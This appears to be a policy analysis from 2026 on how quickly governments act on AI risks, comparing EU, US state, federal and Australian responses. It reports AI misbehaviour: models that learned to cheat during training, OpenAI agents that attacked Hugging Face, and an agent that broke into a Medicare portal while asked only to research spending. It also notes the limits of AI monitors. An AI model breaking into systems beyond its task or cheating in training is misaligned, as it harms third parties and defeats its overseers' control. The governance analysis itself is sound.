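Finding out whether training has taught a model to misbehave is harder to automate. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that forms of cheating had increased during training that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Once researchers knew what had gone wrong, they could use AI monitors to search millions of records for similar behaviour. But it is much less clear how to tell whether a monitor has missed a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

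People also still slow the response to problems. They misjudged an alert on 27 June, and on 20 September they took two and a half hours to stop a run that should have stopped by itself. A company can automate the decision to stop, but false alarms will then interrupt useful research, and managers will be tempted to make the system less sensitive. Outside researchers could help check whether managers have done this. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems, although Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

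## How quickly governments act

OpenAI can decide how much of its systems outside researchers may see, but a government can demand documents or order a company to withdraw a model if the law allows it. Passing such a law often takes years, as critics of *reactive governance*, in which officials adopt rules after seeing a harm or a dangerous capability, point out. But in June 2026 American officials shut off two leading AI models three days after their release.

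An official response has four parts. Somebody in government has to learn of the danger, officials have to decide what to do, they need the legal power to do it, and they have to make companies comply:

> response time = noticing + deciding + gaining legal power + enforcing

In the timing condition, noticing a threat late counts as negative warning time, and the time a government takes to get the power it needs, decide and enforce makes up the lead time. Suppose that noticing, deciding and enforcing take a month each, and that a cyber capability spreads after a lag of four to seven months. A government that already has the power it needs finishes in three months, before the capability has spread. One that must first spend a year passing a law finishes in 15 months, which is eight to 11 months too late.

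### Europe's 63 months

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about 63 months after proposing the Act. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

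Writing and passing the law took about 39 of the 63 months. The other 24 were a grace period in which officials and companies prepared. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply, and that the Commission can now draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

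The 63-month figure somewhat overstates how long Europe took to respond to models like GPT-5. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators worked out most of those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and enforcement began 44 months after that release. That is still more than six times the longest lag AISI measured for cyber skills.

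The high-risk rules, which were the core of the original proposal, will take effect last. They were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the EU has postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The last of the rules will therefore take effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

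### California, New York and Congress

American states have been much faster. California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took less than a year. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which Newsom vetoed, so California took almost 23 months from the first attempt to having a law in effect.

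New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, will take effect about 22 months after it was introduced. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it about three months later, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about a year to prepare.

Other states' bills have failed. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

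Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026. The closest attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that they had already published a draft in early June, so the bill was not a response to the attack.

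The argument has mostly been about whether a federal law should override state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, had objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). At the recent rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would double nine times in three years.

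If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes the timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

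### What officials did within weeks

In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a private letter to Anthropic. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department relied on existing law, though lawyers questioned whether that law authorised the order.

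The order also influenced OpenAI, which hadn't received one. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request. A company is more likely to agree to a voluntary request when it has just seen a rival lose access to its own product.

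The European Commission's AI Office also acted quickly once its powers began. It sent its first information requests three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes the requests as legally binding and says developers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can test a model itself.

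Only some of the Commission's requests bear on the summer's incidents, so the total makes the response look larger than it was. More than 30 went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, so they were about copyright. The relevant requests were a separate set, which went to recipients the Commission did not name and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later, according to Arab48, officials were still reviewing the companies' replies.

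In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into leading AI companies under laws it already enforced. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Baker Botts links the pressure from federal agencies to the summer's break-ins, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

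The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls during training and use, including controls to stop models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
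- a board committee to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord fits on one page and has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding".

The table compares these measures with the slower laws. For the Commission's requests and the accord, timing starts on 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

| Measure | Clock starts | Measure begins | Time | What it can compel |
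|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order | Models released, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | A stop to foreign access |
| EU information requests | 21 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 34 days | Documents and answers |
| White House accord | 21 July 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 70 days | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
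| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | Documents, changes to a model, its withdrawal |

### Why some measures were fast

In the summer of 2026, the Commission, the White House and Congress faced the same incidents. The Commission could demand answers because its powers to do so had just taken effect. Congress had a bill ready but had passed nothing by December. The incidents may explain why officials wanted to act, but they don't seem to have produced new legal powers quickly.

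The timing was also lucky, because if OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2025, the Commission would have had to wait more than a year before it could enforce a request about the attack. The Commission would probably have sent some of the August requests even if there had been no incident, especially the ones about copyright.

The accord was not legally binding, which is the most likely reason it was agreed so quickly. Companies had little to object to in a page of promises that nobody could enforce. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, including the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so it does nothing to delay the spread of a capability. A weak measure can still be useful if companies want to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators before the accord existed.

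### What followed the accord and the agreement with China

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and the group first met later that month. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its tasks include determining whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for harm, which would give the government another way to act without waiting for Congress.

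The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December, nine weeks after they signed. By 31 December they are to set up the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

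If the companies meet those dates, the basic controls will be in place about six months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. That would be faster than California's law but much harder to check, since each company chooses its own auditor and no regulator can punish a company for hiring a lenient one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

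The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks in late September, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would take place no later than November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was still being built on 11 November, when the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) covered a speech by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said each country would use it to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its models. Officials planned to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen around 18–19 November, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

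The precedent is the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments agreed to it and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI channel has an extra difficulty, because a government may not know what an AI agent inside a private company has done, whereas it knows when it has launched a missile. In Australia's case, even the company didn't know for weeks.

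### How Australia found out about the Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent used an unreleased model and lacked the usual safeguards. It retrieved data that wasn't public, though OpenAI says it saw no patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Dates are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

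| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
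| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the incident 92 days after it happened. For the first 83 of those days, OpenAI told no one in the Australian government. It took up to 54 days to find the incident in a review of billions of training and test runs, and then at least 29 more to report it. Services Australia lost another day and a half because OpenAI had written to an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency then needed most of the following week to confirm the flaw and pass the news up.

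A legal duty to report would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had had to notify Australia within 15 days of finding the incident, the deadline Utah's bill proposed for reports to its own state office, the news would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have brought the news forward by almost four weeks. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident, but better monitoring inside the laboratory would have.

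Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The legislation will therefore come at least six months after the break-in, and probably later.

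### Laws that fix on the wrong target

Acting quickly helps little if the law covers the wrong thing. California's reporting duty probably would not have applied to the Medicare break-in even if it had happened in California. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the break-in hurt nobody. Legislators had reason to keep the definition narrow, since a regulator with thousands of reports of minor faults could overlook the serious ones. But a break-in like this gives warning before anyone is hurt, and governments that want to respond to evidence need to hear about it.

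European law has a similar difficulty with unreleased models. The AI Act's duties apply to models that developers put on the EU market, but the Medicare agent ran on a model OpenAI was still testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. It isn't clear how far that lets her officials investigate a model that isn't available in the EU.

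Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, so the FRONTIER Act would cover its developer. If the computing needed for the same skill fell tenfold in two years, roughly the drop Mosaic claimed in the cost of matching GPT-3, another company could then train an equivalent with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the law. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A threshold still makes sense for following the frontier, and the EU reduced the problem by letting the Commission change its threshold without passing a new law.

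The export order did not fit the threat because officials used the legal power they had. They worried that anyone could get round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but export law controls what foreigners can obtain. As written, the order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American criminals, although in practice everybody lost access.

Rules also cost money when they conflict. American states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. That figure is weak evidence because it depends on the group's assumptions about how much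 faster companies would adopt AI. The age-check conflict is a better argument, and large companies can cope with it more easily than small ones.

### Standing powers as preparation

People who favour responding to evidence can reasonably answer that a government can reduce all these delays by passing a general law in advance and leaving the details until it knows more. The government needs powers to demand information and, in serious cases, to stop the use of a model. It also needs a duty on companies to report incidents, and staff who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock make a proposal of this kind, to build regulatory capacity early without settling detailed rules. Such a system eliminates the third part of the response time and shortens the others. The Commission's three weeks in August are the best example so far.

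This was still a form of preparation, because the Commission could act in three weeks only after legislators and officials had spent 63 months getting it the power. If they had waited for an AI agent to break into a company before proposing the law, and worked at the same pace, enforcement would have begun in late 2031. Both sides can accept this, which narrows their disagreement. People who would build defences early have to concede that the Commission didn't need to predict the Hugging Face attack, while those who would wait must accept that somebody has to begin the legal work years before there is evidence.

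Some standing powers are riskier than others. A duty to report incidents takes some of companies' staff time and does little harm if no serious incident occurs. The power to shut down a model is more dangerous because a later government may misuse it, as Bostrom warned about surveillance. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the company was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved to blacklist it after they disagreed about military uses of its models. The reporting doesn't show that this dispute influenced the order. But Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and without published criteria outsiders had no good way to judge the decision.

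Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*. Its complaint was that this order was not fair or based on facts. A law written in advance could require officials to give written reasons, set an end date and allow a quick appeal. It is much harder to add those protections in the three days after a model's release.

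Regulators also need people and equipment to use their legal powers. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the right to evaluate models, it was still building secure facilities for testing the most advanced ones. The Commission had known since 2024 when it would gain this right. Until the facilities are ready, it has to judge those models largely from what their developers choose to show it or from other people's tests.
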